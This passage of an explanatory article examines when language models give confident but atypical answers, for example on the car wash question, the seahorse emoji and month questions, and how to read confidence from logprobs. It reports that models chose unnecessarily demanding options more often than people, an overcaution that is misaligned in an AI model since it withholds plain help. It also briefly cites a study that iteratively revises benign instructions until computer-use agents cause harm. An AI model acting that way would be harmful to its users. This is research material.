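Human raters chose the demanding option in 96.5% of cases where it was necessary and 9.8% where it wasn't, so their selectivity was 0.867. Of ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did better, at 0.876, and Llama 4 Scout came last at 0.410. Claude Opus 4.6 practically never missed a requirement, but it chose the demanding option in 18% of cases that didn't call for it, and GPT-5.4 did so in 31%. All ten models chose the demanding option unnecessarily more often than they missed a requirement, so on the whole they were too cautious. The exception was the car wash type of question, where some object has to be present and models still often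 missed that requirement.

The human figures are somewhat inflated, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Five trained volunteers judged each version of a question, and a question stayed in the set only if at least four of the five agreed on it. This removed 41 of 141 candidate questions. The remaining set is therefore useful for finding atypical answers, but it can't be used to study questions that divide people. The answer options also differed slightly, because raters could also say "both", "depends" or "neither" and the models couldn't.

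### How strongly the models prefer walking

Li and colleagues also measured confidence without repeated runs. They compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, gave to "walk" and "drive" as the final answer. They phrased the question in six ways, with the car wash 100 meters away.

Six of the seven models preferred "walk" for every phrasing. Their average preference ranged from 2.2 to 13.8 on a logarithmic scale. If we count only the two answers, these values correspond to probabilities for "walk" of about 90% and 99.9999%. We often can't tell such models apart from ten runs, because a model at 90% will say "walk" all ten times about a third of the time.

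The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" a higher probability than "walk" for all six phrasings, but in Opper's test it answered "walk" in nine out of ten runs. Opper used a different distance and wording and required written reasoning, whereas Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the model wrote anything. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so it would be wrong to call GPT-OSS-120B typical or atypical on this question without specifying the setup.

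The researchers then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. As a control, they asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. In every model, the preference for walking faded similarly with distance for both questions. The need to bring the car should have made distance irrelevant, but it only made "walk" less likely by a roughly constant amount on the logarithmic scale. The six models that preferred walking switched to "drive" at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. If the viral question had put the car wash 5 kilometers away, they would have given the same answer as most people, and their reliance on distance would have gone unnoticed.

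*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It uses 1,145 requests that contain a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and numbers that might prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, but it spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Without a human baseline, we can't tell from these scores whether people would do better.

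These scores compare the models' answers with the right answers, not with people's answers. People also overlook impossible premises. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Wu and colleagues also kept the requests that had made a strong model fail, and they say their test does not estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. We therefore can't tell how many of the failures are atypical.

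### Retests since February

Later tests of the car wash question are hard to compare with the Rapidata poll because most changed something. For example, *The Carwash Test*, a series of trials between March 22 and May 3, 2026, mentions only that the car is dirty, leaves the reader to infer that the user wants to wash it, and puts the car wash 100 feet away. Each configuration got one attempt per session. According to chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, models answered wrongly more often than not in the March trials.

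Text placed before the question can also change a model's answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 said "drive" in 100 out of 100 runs with a short system prompt that made it spell out the situation and the task first. When the same instructions were inside a long system prompt of the kind companies use in products, it said "drive" in none of 20 runs. The people in the Rapidata poll saw only the question, so their answers are a baseline for models given the question alone.

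Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* shows a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering "drive" with the right explanation. That is encouraging, but a single run is compatible with a true rate of correct answers as low as 2.5%.

The question has also become famous, so a model that has read about the test may pass it without having become better at similar questions. In another of Opper's later polls, Sonar Pro gave the sensible answer and cited the published car wash test in support. People who saw the viral posts also know the answer now, so a new poll would probably find more than 71.5% of people choosing "drive". A fair comparison would need a question that is new to both people and models.

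### The seahorse emoji

In September 2025, many users noticed that chatbots behaved strangely when asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. In a post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel asked several models whether there is one, yes or no. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Yes" in every run.

Unlike the "Yes" about Obama, this answer is false on any reading of the question. But it may not be atypical, because many people also believe that the emoji exists, and some are sure they remember it.

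Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggests two possible reasons why models believe that a seahorse emoji exists. They may have learned it from training data written by people who believe it. Or models and people may have reached the belief separately, since many other sea creatures have emojis and it is reasonable to assume that the seahorse does too. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

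Vogel also looked inside a model, using a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, or vector. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step to the vector from an earlier layer, to see which tokens would score highest if the model stopped there. Using it requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on GPT-5 or Claude. When Vogel had an open-weight model try to write the emoji, tokens for "sea" and "horse" appeared in the intermediate layers.

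*Is there a seahorse emoji?* gives Brian Huang's explanation of what happens next. To write a token, the model has to build a vector similar to the one that represents it. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". The output step compares this vector with those of existing tokens. None of them is a seahorse emoji, so the model writes a near neighbor, such as a fish or horse emoji. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model may apologize and try again with the same result, and this can go on for some time.

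This explains the repeated failed attempts well, but it doesn't explain the "Yes". A model could build the same vector without claiming that the emoji exists, just as a person can imagine one. A model that answers "Yes" in one word never has to write the emoji, so it never encounters the missing token. Vogel's two suggestions are the only available explanations for the "Yes", and both predict that people will often make the same mistake.

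How often people make this mistake matters here, because "many people" could mean 10% or 80%. If most people say "Yes", the models are making an error that is common among their users too. If only a minority do, the models' answer is atypical, like "walk" in the car wash test. A poll could settle this by asking people the same yes-or-no question and having them answer from memory, without checking the emoji keyboard on their phones.

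## How the prompt brings out a near-certain answer

The Obama prompt limits the reply to one word and gives no date, and GPT-4.1 answers it without writing any reasoning first. Any of these could push probability onto a single answer. Changing them one at a time would test this, but nobody has reported doing so for the month questions. Researchers have done it for other kinds of question, sometimes with unexpected results.

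### The one-word limit

A one-word limit rules out caveats such as "Yes, if you mean 2016". It also leaves little room for a clarifying question, although GPT-5 sometimes responded with "Year?"

A one-word limit may have made ChatGPT's answers worse in another example from the user who tested it on extinct animals. He said he needed 12 stars for an art project and asked, in one word, whether an American flag would have 12 stars he could cut out. ChatGPT answered "No". It answered "Yes" for 13 stars, the number on the original flag, and "No" again for 14. Most people would presumably say "Yes" each time, since the current flag has 50. When he changed the wording slightly and removed the one-word limit, ChatGPT answered that 50 stars were more than enough. He made both changes at once, so we can't tell which of them helped.

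*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) varied only whether the prompt limited the answer to one word. The study gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each and with no system prompt. About 95% of the answers to the tree prompt were "oak". Without the limit, "oak" was still the first tree named in 95% of replies, "apple" stayed at about 84% of fruits, and "rose" fell from 93% to 85% of flowers. The main exception was people's names. When asked for a painter, models most often named Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

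So a one-word limit does not generally create near-unanimous answers. But the result is weaker evidence about questions with two readings, because any tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree" and needs no caveat.

Parikh also compared the models with American undergraduates in 20 categories, and in 18 of them the most common answer made up a larger share of the models' answers. Only 31% of the students named an oak first. The models' answers were most atypical for countries. The United States was the first answer of 66% of the students, but the models named it only twice in 820 answers. This is probably mostly because a model has no home country, though "United States" is also two words. The comparison is loose because the students, tested around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could, and only their first answers are counted here.

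Asking for a particular data format can have a larger effect than asking for one word. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) requested answers in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain chat and 64% in JSON. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 named "cerulean" in none of 20 chat runs but in all 20 JSON runs. Asking for the word in square brackets made the answers slightly more varied, so stricter formats don't always narrow them.

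### Does the limit force a guess?

One commenter on Betley's post objected that a model told to answer in a single word can't ask for clarification, or say it lacks information, without disobeying. On this view, the "Yes" about Obama mostly shows that developers have prioritized obedience, and is weak evidence of what the model believes.

Betley accepts that this is an important point but gives three replies. Full sentences can also mislead, like the one about Alabama "in June". GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 guess differently under the same limit. And Gemini's written reasoning about mammoths seems confused in a way that the need to follow instructions doesn't explain.

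The second reply is the strongest. "No" is also a single word, so the length limit can explain why a model has to guess, but not why its guess differs from a person's or an older model's. The first reply is weaker because one sentence is still a tight limit. ChatGPT's "Yes" about mammoths is better evidence because it was given with no limit.

The objection still matters for how we interpret the probability. A "Yes" at close to 100% means that the model will almost certainly write that word when it has to choose one, but it might be less sure that the user meant any December if it could discuss the question. Loosening the limit can also help. The same ChatGPT user got fewer mistakes on an ambiguous question about birds when he replaced "Answer succinctly" with "Be wordy only if you have to".

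### "No" as a verdict, a word and the last option

A model can lean toward "no" because the answer rejects something, because of the word itself, or because it comes last in "yes or no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these reasons using 20 moral dilemmas. The study ran 1.35 million trials on ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. Only the Gemini models had a system prompt, which was a line about format.

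Each dilemma includes an action that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The question is either whether the model approves of this action or whether it opposes it. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one version should answer "no" to the other. Let $d$ be the probability that the model's answer favors the action when "yes" means favoring it, minus the same probability when "no" means favoring it. A consistent model scores 0, one that always answers "yes" scores 1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1.

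Huang measured $d$ with "yes" printed first ($d_{\text{yf}}$) and with "no" printed first ($d_{\text{nf}}$). Averaging the two cancels the effect of position, and half their difference isolates it:

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}}}{2}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, with $d_{\text{yf}} = -0.91$, although it gave fewer usable answers than planned. The word accounted for −0.70 and position for −0.21, so the model favored both "no" and the option printed last. Printing "no" first would reduce the bias to −0.49, since the two effects would then oppose each other.

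This still doesn't separate the word "no" from rejecting something. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label meant what. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no preference for either verdict (0.04 towards the affirmative one), so its earlier preference was for the word itself.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning was the reverse case. Its $d_{\text{yf}}$ was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary check that reverses the question. But with neutral labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Presumably a bias towards the word "no" had hidden this preference.

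The "Yes" about Obama probably doesn't come from a simple preference for "yes", because GPT-4.1 gave "yes" only 20% when Betley asked about Nazis on the 12th of December. In Huang's study, format also mattered most when a model was nearly undecided, and hardly at all when it clearly favored one side. But that study used moral dilemmas, and nobody has run the same design on the month questions.

A better test than reversing a month question is to keep the question and change the labels, with A for yes and B for no in half the runs and the reverse in the other half. If a model takes "Were mammoths extinct in December?" to be about any December, it can truthfully answer "Yes" both to that and to "Were mammoths alive in December?", so reversing the question would not settle the matter.

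Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Although the models were free to hedge, 97.5% of the 23,035 replies committed to one side, and the results agreed well with the models' numerical ratings. The same approach would suit the month questions, with a second model recording whether each answer was yes, no or neither.

### Nine ways of asking about insurance

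Some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people understand by words such as "landscaping". To test whether this is sensible, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 scenarios in which an insurance claim depends on the meaning of a word. They asked about each scenario in nine formats, including "yes or no", "no or yes", questions with "not", statements to agree or disagree with, and lettered options in either order. They took each model's verdict from the probabilities of its first token.

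This is one of the few studies of answer format with a human baseline. It uses existing answers from more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 per scenario.

In the plain "yes or no" format, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of them gave it in all 138. Such a model hardly responds to the scenario, even though its answers may look consistent.

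Across the nine formats, the models gave at least one conflicting verdict in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure makes the models seem less consistent than they are, because a single conflict among the nine formats counts and some formats are convoluted. One asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that somebody is not covered, which many people would also get wrong. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 scenarios. But even a simpler change, adding "not" to the statement that a model had to agree with, moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in Llama-70B and by 46 points in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers had already allowed for the reversed meaning of "yes", so the share should not have changed.

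GPT-4 in the plain format matched people most closely. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered" ($R^2 = 0.60$). With the best possible cutoff, they predicted the human majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

GPT-4 gave a confident but atypical answer in one insurance scenario. Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17% of people said she was covered. GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than its probability for "not covered", which means about 93% for "covered" if those were the only two options.

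The prompt may be partly responsible. It told GPT-4 to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub is one, but the more obvious problem is that paint isn't water. The human respondents apparently didn't get this instruction, so they could more easily focus on the paint.

Most of the 15 models had little or no post-training, and GPT-4 is old. Purushothama and colleagues mention a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in format but still did not track human judgments well, so stable answers can be atypical.

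### Reasoning, explanations and dates

Turning reasoning on reduced some of the biases that Huang measured. Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 moved 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, heavy reasoning nearly removed the effect of option order but not the bias towards a particular word. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

In the one-word census, Parikh tested 25 models with reasoning on and off, and 22 gave answers closer to those of other models when it was on. Those answers weren't necessarily closer to people's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Yes" to the mammoth question after reasoning. We therefore can't assume that more reasoning makes a confident answer less confident or more typical.

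The name of a reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's trials and Sonnet 5 wrote none in 99.1%. GPT-5 may likewise have done no reasoning in many of Betley's runs at the "minimal" setting.

An explanation can have some of the same effect if it comes before the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested this with survey questions about affordable housing. Each of three models gave a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, or the explanation followed by the choice.

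| Model | Choice first: agreement with choice alone | Explanation first: agreement with choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma | 98.6% | 64.7% |

About a third of Gemma's answers change when it has to explain itself before answering, although they look very stable otherwise. These figures don't show which answers were closer to people's. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) also found that the order of explanation and answer affected predictions in models that answer questions about images.

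A missing date has a less direct effect. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two small OLMo2 models for the current year in ten ways. After the first stage of post-training, both models named 2023 every time, with an average probability of only 60% in one and 53% in the other. But an error of a few years would not change the answer about Obama.

A missing date does not always lead a model away from the present. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, lists several mistakes that systems make when a question doesn't state a period, including assuming that it is about the most recent event. On Betley's questions, that assumption would have produced the human answer.

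### Text that comes before the question

The same ChatGPT user asked which god an ancient Roman would turn to for help with "fertility and motherly relations", offering Apollo, Vulcan, Ceres, Cupid and Venus as choices. ChatGPT answered with one word, "Ceres". He then added a few sentences before the question, saying he worked for NASA on missions to Earth's "twin" and that his favorite planet was the second from the sun. ChatGPT now answered "Venus", although the added sentences never mentioned Venus by name.

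He says this was completely reliable in his own informal testing but doesn't say how many times he tried it. "Venus" isn't a bad answer, because the Romans also worshipped her as a mother. The example is useful because the same question got a different answer.

Controlled studies have found a weaker version of this effect. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) calls it semantic leakage and reports it in 13 models. As the title suggests, a model told that someone likes yellow may be more likely to say that person drives a school bus.

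*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether an irrelevant detail has to be about the person in the question to influence a model's text. The study compared the text a model wrote with and without the detail, and counted how often the text written with the detail was closer to it in meaning. Every model scored above the 50% expected by chance, even when the detail was about somebody else. This fits the Venus example, where the preamble was about the user and the question was about a Roman.

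In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), seven models had to write stories without revealing a secret word from the prompt. They never wrote the word, but its meaning influenced the stories enough for another model to detect it. Telling a model to ignore earlier text may therefore not be enough, and asking each question in a fresh conversation is safer. However, these studies measure small shifts in open-ended writing, and none shows an irrelevant preamble making a model switch from one near-certain factual answer to the opposite one.

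### How to look for more such questions

Somebody found the month questions by chance. A more systematic search could start from ordinary questions and remove a detail that people would fill in without thinking, such as the year, the country or the purpose of an errand. Only questions that become ambiguous would be useful here. Wallat and colleagues point out that some questions still have only one answer without their date and just become harder.

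The next step is to paraphrase each candidate, because small changes in wording can alter how confident a model seems. In Parikh's census, "diamond" made up 30% of answers when models had to name a gemstone and 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone", although fewer models answered that version.

Then one element of the prompt should change at a time. For "Were any mammoths still alive in December?", the changes could be these:

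| Element | First version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | single word | no limit |
| Date | none | a line giving today's date |
| Month | "in December" | "last December" |
| Labels | "yes" or "no" | A or B, with both assignments |
| Reasoning | off | on, counting the tokens it writes |
| Explanation | none | before the answer |

Changing one element at a time requires few tests, but it can miss effects that cancel each other out, as they seem to have done in Luna, so the elements that matter should also be tested in combination. Six elements with two versions each would give 64 combinations, so it makes sense to narrow the list first.

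Each version of the prompt needs repeated runs, and a striking result needs new runs, because some of the oddest answers picked from hundreds of questions will be flukes. Parikh looked at answers that a model gave in all four JSON runs and never in chat. When he did 20 more runs in each format, about a fifth of these differences did not replicate. The settings also need checking, since 47 of the 105 models in the census did not apply a requested temperature of zero, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

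Finally, the search can find confident or wrong answers without a human baseline, but it needs one to tell whether those answers are atypical.

Software can automate part of the search. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained one model to write prompts that make another model produce an exact string or behave in a way described in ordinary language. In principle, the description could be "gives a confident answer that most people would not give", but the system would need a way to score answers against it. If another language model did the scoring, it might also fail to recognize that an answer is atypical.

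*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched for harmful behavior in agents that operate a computer. Its program starts with a harmless task, makes a small change to the instruction, checks what the agent does, and revises the instruction again. Between 69% and 86% of the successful cases needed at least one revision, so a single round of candidate questions would probably miss many odd answers too. The researchers found that success fell when they removed the check on the quality of the revised instructions. A search for atypical answers would need a similar check, because a program rewarded only for odd answers could write questions so confusing that people would also disagree about them.

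## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Figures like the "close to 100%" for GPT-4.1's answer about Obama come from logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities. The arithmetic is simple, but there are several ways to get it wrong.

### From logprobs to the probability of an answer

A programmer first has to request the logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, one API setting returns the logprob of every token in the answer. Another also returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, which shows what the model might have written instead.

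Betley has published one such list for GPT-4.1. He doesn't give the prompt, but it was evidently a yes-or-no question. These are seven of the 20 entries, the last being the least likely of the 20:

| Token | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.536 | 58.5% |
| No | −0.911 | 40.2% |
| 453 | −6.848 | 0.106% |
| Complex | −7.473 | 0.057% |
| Sorry | −8.661 | 0.017% |
| YES | −8.973 | 0.013% |
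| - (a hyphen) | −9.098 | 0.011% |

A logprob is a natural logarithm, so raising $e$ to that power recovers the probability:

$$e^{-0.536} \approx 0.585, \qquad e^{-0.911} \approx 0.402$$

The next step is to add up the probabilities of each answer's variants, because "Yes", "yes" and "YES" mean the same thing but are separate tokens. In Betley's list, adding "YES" leaves the total at 58.5%. In other cases the difference could be large. If a model gave 55% to "Yes" and 43% to "yes", the total would be 98%, but neither token's probability alone would show that the model was so confident.

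Replies that decline to choose need a separate category. Leaving them out and reporting "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" makes almost no difference here, because "Complex", "Sorry" and "Unknown" together get less than 0.1%. But GPT-5 often answered the month questions with "Unclear" or "Year?". If a model gave 60% to "Year?", 39% to "Yes" and 1% to "No", counting only "Yes" and "No" would put "Yes" at 97.5%, although the model would usually ask for the year.

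We also have to decide how to count tokens that aren't on the list. Betley's 20 probabilities add up to 99.25%, which leaves 0.75% for all other tokens, including "yes" in lower case. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of protecting exercises against AI cheating, counts unlisted variants as zero, which can only underestimate an answer's total. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead give an unlisted token the lowest probability on the list, which is the most it could have. For "yes", the two methods give 0% and 0.011%. Even if all of the remaining 0.75% belonged to variants of "Yes", the total would rise only to 59.3%.

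This works only if the service reports the original probabilities. Some services might rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 100%, in which case *Fighting Fire with Fire* counts answers instead. OpenAI evidently didn't rescale Betley's list, since it adds up to less than 100%.

For an answer of several tokens, we multiply the probabilities, or equivalently add the logprobs and exponentiate the sum:

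$$P(t_1, \ldots, t_n \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{question}, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}) = \exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{logprob}_i\Big)$$

If a model gives each of an answer's ten tokens a probability of 95%, the probability that it will write the whole answer is the product, about 60%. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers who compare answers of different lengths often average the log probabilities instead, which corresponds to 95% per token here.

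The probability of an alternative answer is harder to measure when the answer is several tokens long. As *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out, the service returns logprobs only along the sequence that the model wrote. If GPT-4.1 answers "Adolf Hitler" to the question about Germany, the list at the second position shows what else might have followed "Adolf", but not what would have followed "Olaf". The list at the first position still gives an upper limit, because "Olaf Scholz" can't be more probable than its first token.

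### Steps of 1/16

Betley subtracted the highest logprob from all the others and found that every difference was a multiple of 1/16 (0.0625), apart from tiny errors, even though the logprobs themselves look like ordinary unrounded decimals. The difference between "Yes" and "No", for example, is 0.375, or six times 1/16. He tried this with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The difference between two logprobs is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. One step changes that ratio by a factor of

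$$e^{1/16} \approx 1.064$$

so we know how many times likelier "Yes" is than "No" only to within about 6%. The list puts the ratio at 1.45. The nearest other values it could have shown are 1.37 and 1.55, which would have put "Yes" at about 57% or 60%.

The pattern suggests where the rounding happens. At a temperature of 1, taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log P(i) = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

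The last term is the same for every token. If the software rounds the raw scores $z_i$ to multiples of 1/16 and then subtracts this unrounded term from each, the results will look unrounded, but the differences between them will still be multiples of 1/16.

It is less clear why the scores are rounded. Betley passes on a guess generated by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, that the cause is quantization (storing numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing time). A commenter suspects that OpenAI rounds the scores to stop people from stealing part of the model. Such theft is possible, since Chauvin and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's output layer from its logprobs, but neither explanation has been confirmed. If GPT-4.1 also draws its tokens using the rounded scores, the reported probabilities are the ones it uses, and the rounding does not make them inaccurate.

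The steps have little effect on the probability of a confident answer. If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates and the logprob of "Yes" is 4 higher, "Yes" has a probability of 98.2%. Increasing the difference by one step raises that to 98.3%.

Variation between requests causes more trouble. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average. They explain that a service processes many users' requests together, and these can slightly affect one another's results. The service may also send successive requests to different hardware. The sampling temperature can't explain the variation, because it affects which token the software draws and not the logprobs they recorded. Sending a prompt several times and averaging the results is therefore better than relying on one reading.

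The model behind a name can also change. The same researchers checked 189 endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. Among 14 endpoints at the hosting company Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes. When comparing "in December" with "last December", sending both versions at about the same time helps avoid mistaking a change in the service for an effect of the wording.

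Percentages also hide differences between very confident answers. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) obtained logprob-based scores from two models, Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Between 65% and 94% of the scores were above 0.99, and many became identical when rounded to four decimals. The log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, make these differences visible, since a probability of 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9999% gives 13.8. Betley's "close to 100%" could mean either, and the prompt would presumably have to change much more to reverse an answer at 13.8 than one at 4.6.

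### A mountain with two heights

At temperature 1, the frequencies of answers in repeated sampling should match the token probabilities. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, an article from the winter of 2024–25, shows that they do in at least one case, using models that are now old. The experiment tested the models on the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland. A survey in 2016 corrected the figure from 1,622 to 1,611 meters, but many websites still gave the old one.

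The models wrote the height as three tokens, "1", a comma, and then "611" or "622". At the third token, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gave "611" a probability of 75.3% and "622" 23.7%. These probabilities are conditional on the model having already written "1,", so the probability of each full height would be somewhat lower if the model might have begun differently.

GPT-4o gave the corrected figure a much higher probability, with 99.3% for "611" and 0.7% for "622". In the article's 500 runs at a temperature of 1, it gave the corrected height 494 times and the old one six times. At a probability of 0.7%, we would expect three or four old answers, so six is well within chance. But the 500 runs alone are compatible with any rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%, so when the less likely answer is rare, logprobs can measure its probability with far fewer runs than sampling.

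When the irrelevant sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account." was added before the question, GPT-4o assigned a probability of 67.9% to the old height and 32.1% to the corrected one. The odds in favor of the old height rose about 300-fold. In the ChatGPT interface, the model gave the old height and said that it matched the bank balance perfectly.

The bank balance didn't mislead Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which even described 1,622 as an outdated figure. Yet it gave that same figure when asked for a table of the highest point in each Australian state. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may give the height more reliably. But the experiment shows why 99.3%, the probability of one continuation of one prompt, shouldn't be taken as a general measure of GPT-4o's knowledge of the height.

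The article explains the split by saying that the model learned both heights from its training data. That is plausible, but the author didn't count how often each height appears there, so we can't conclude from the split that about three quarters of the sources gave the corrected figure.

### Fact, reading and wording

A token probability doesn't show whether it reflects the facts a model has or the reading it prefers, as with the two imagined models that both gave "Yes" 98%. It also depends on how the model chooses to phrase its answer. We can add this third factor to the formula for readings. For a text that expresses a particular answer,

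$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{readings}} P(\text{reading}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reading}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{answer, reading})$$

where every factor also depends on the question. Imagine asking three models in mid-2025 who ruled Germany on the 7th of December. All three give the text "Scholz" a probability of 60%, for different reasons. The numbers are invented, and no reading except the latest December leads to "Scholz".

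| Model | Takes it to mean the latest December | Then thinks of Scholz | Then writes "Scholz", not "Olaf Scholz" | Probability of "Scholz" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| B | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| C | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Adding up the probabilities of the variants raises model C to 100% and doesn't change the others. Adding the year to the question raises model A to 100% but leaves model B at 60%. Real models may mix all three kinds of uncertainty, and adding the year could also change how a model phrases its answer, so the three are rarely this easy to separate.

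Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, describe dependence on wording as a major limitation of confidence measures based on token probabilities. They also tested eight open-weight models of the time on about eight paraphrases of each question or statement, and confidence often differed between paraphrases. A high probability for a single phrasing is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond to the same question worded differently.

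### When the model reasons first

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer token depends on the reasoning it has just written. To get the probability of the answer to the question itself, we have to average over the different reasoning texts the model might have produced:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a \mid q, r_k)$$

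Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, and $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ the reasoning texts from $K$ separate runs. In the earlier example, the reasoning settled on "any December" in seven runs out of ten. If "Yes" gets 99.9% in those runs and 0.1% in the other three, the average is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.999 + 3 \times 0.001}{10} \approx 0.70$$

In this example, we could have skipped the logprobs and counted seven "Yes" answers out of ten. Averaging probabilities is more precise than this count only if the model is still undecided at the end of some runs. If the reasoning nearly always settles the answer, the two methods give almost the same result, and only more runs would improve the estimate.

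*Fighting Fire with Fire* uses the same kind of average for repeated calls and gives a cautious lower limit for the true probability:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2K}}\right\}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the average and $\eta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is too high. With 30 calls and a risk of 5%, the subtraction is 22 percentage points, so even an average of 100% would give a limit of only 78%. The subtraction is this large because the formula must hold however the probabilities vary between calls. With the exact method for counts, 30 identical answers give a limit of about 90% at the same risk. The study used 30 counted answers for its main results, mainly so that it could treat all providers alike.

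### Other measures of confidence

Some measures don't need the logprobs of the answer at all, and others use logprobs from a second question.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Text only |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask if it is true, and read the probability of "True" | Logprobs, or many runs |
| Agreement among samples | Ask repeatedly and compare the answers | Text only |
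| Semantic entropy | Group repeated answers by meaning and measure the spread over the groups | Text, and a way to compare meanings |
| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally | The model's weights, and usually labelled examples |

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three forms of stated confidence on GPT-4.1 and other models. The model can give one answer with one probability, a fixed number of guesses with a probability for each, or a full distribution over all possible answers. In the paper's example of the second form, the probabilities of the model's two guesses add up to 110%. In the third form, the model must make the probabilities add up to one and can assign the remainder to "None of the above". This form might suit the month questions, because a model that has to list the possible answers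 about Obama has to consider "No".

The confidence scores that models write tend to be coarse. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 gave the same confidence of 0.9 on half of the examples from 12 datasets. They therefore showed a model two questions with its answers and asked which answer it was more confident about. After many such comparisons, they calculated a score for each question with methods like those used for chess ratings. This ranks the questions more finely, but a question's rank isn't the probability that its answer is right.

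To measure P(True), Mahaut and colleagues ask the model whether a statement is true and read the logprob of "Yes". They contrast this with P(I know), the probability that the model can answer a question correctly. P(True) has a weakness on the month questions, because the statement "Barack Obama was still serving as president in December" leaves the year open just as the question does. A model that takes the question to be about any December would probably read the statement the same way and judge its answer to be true.

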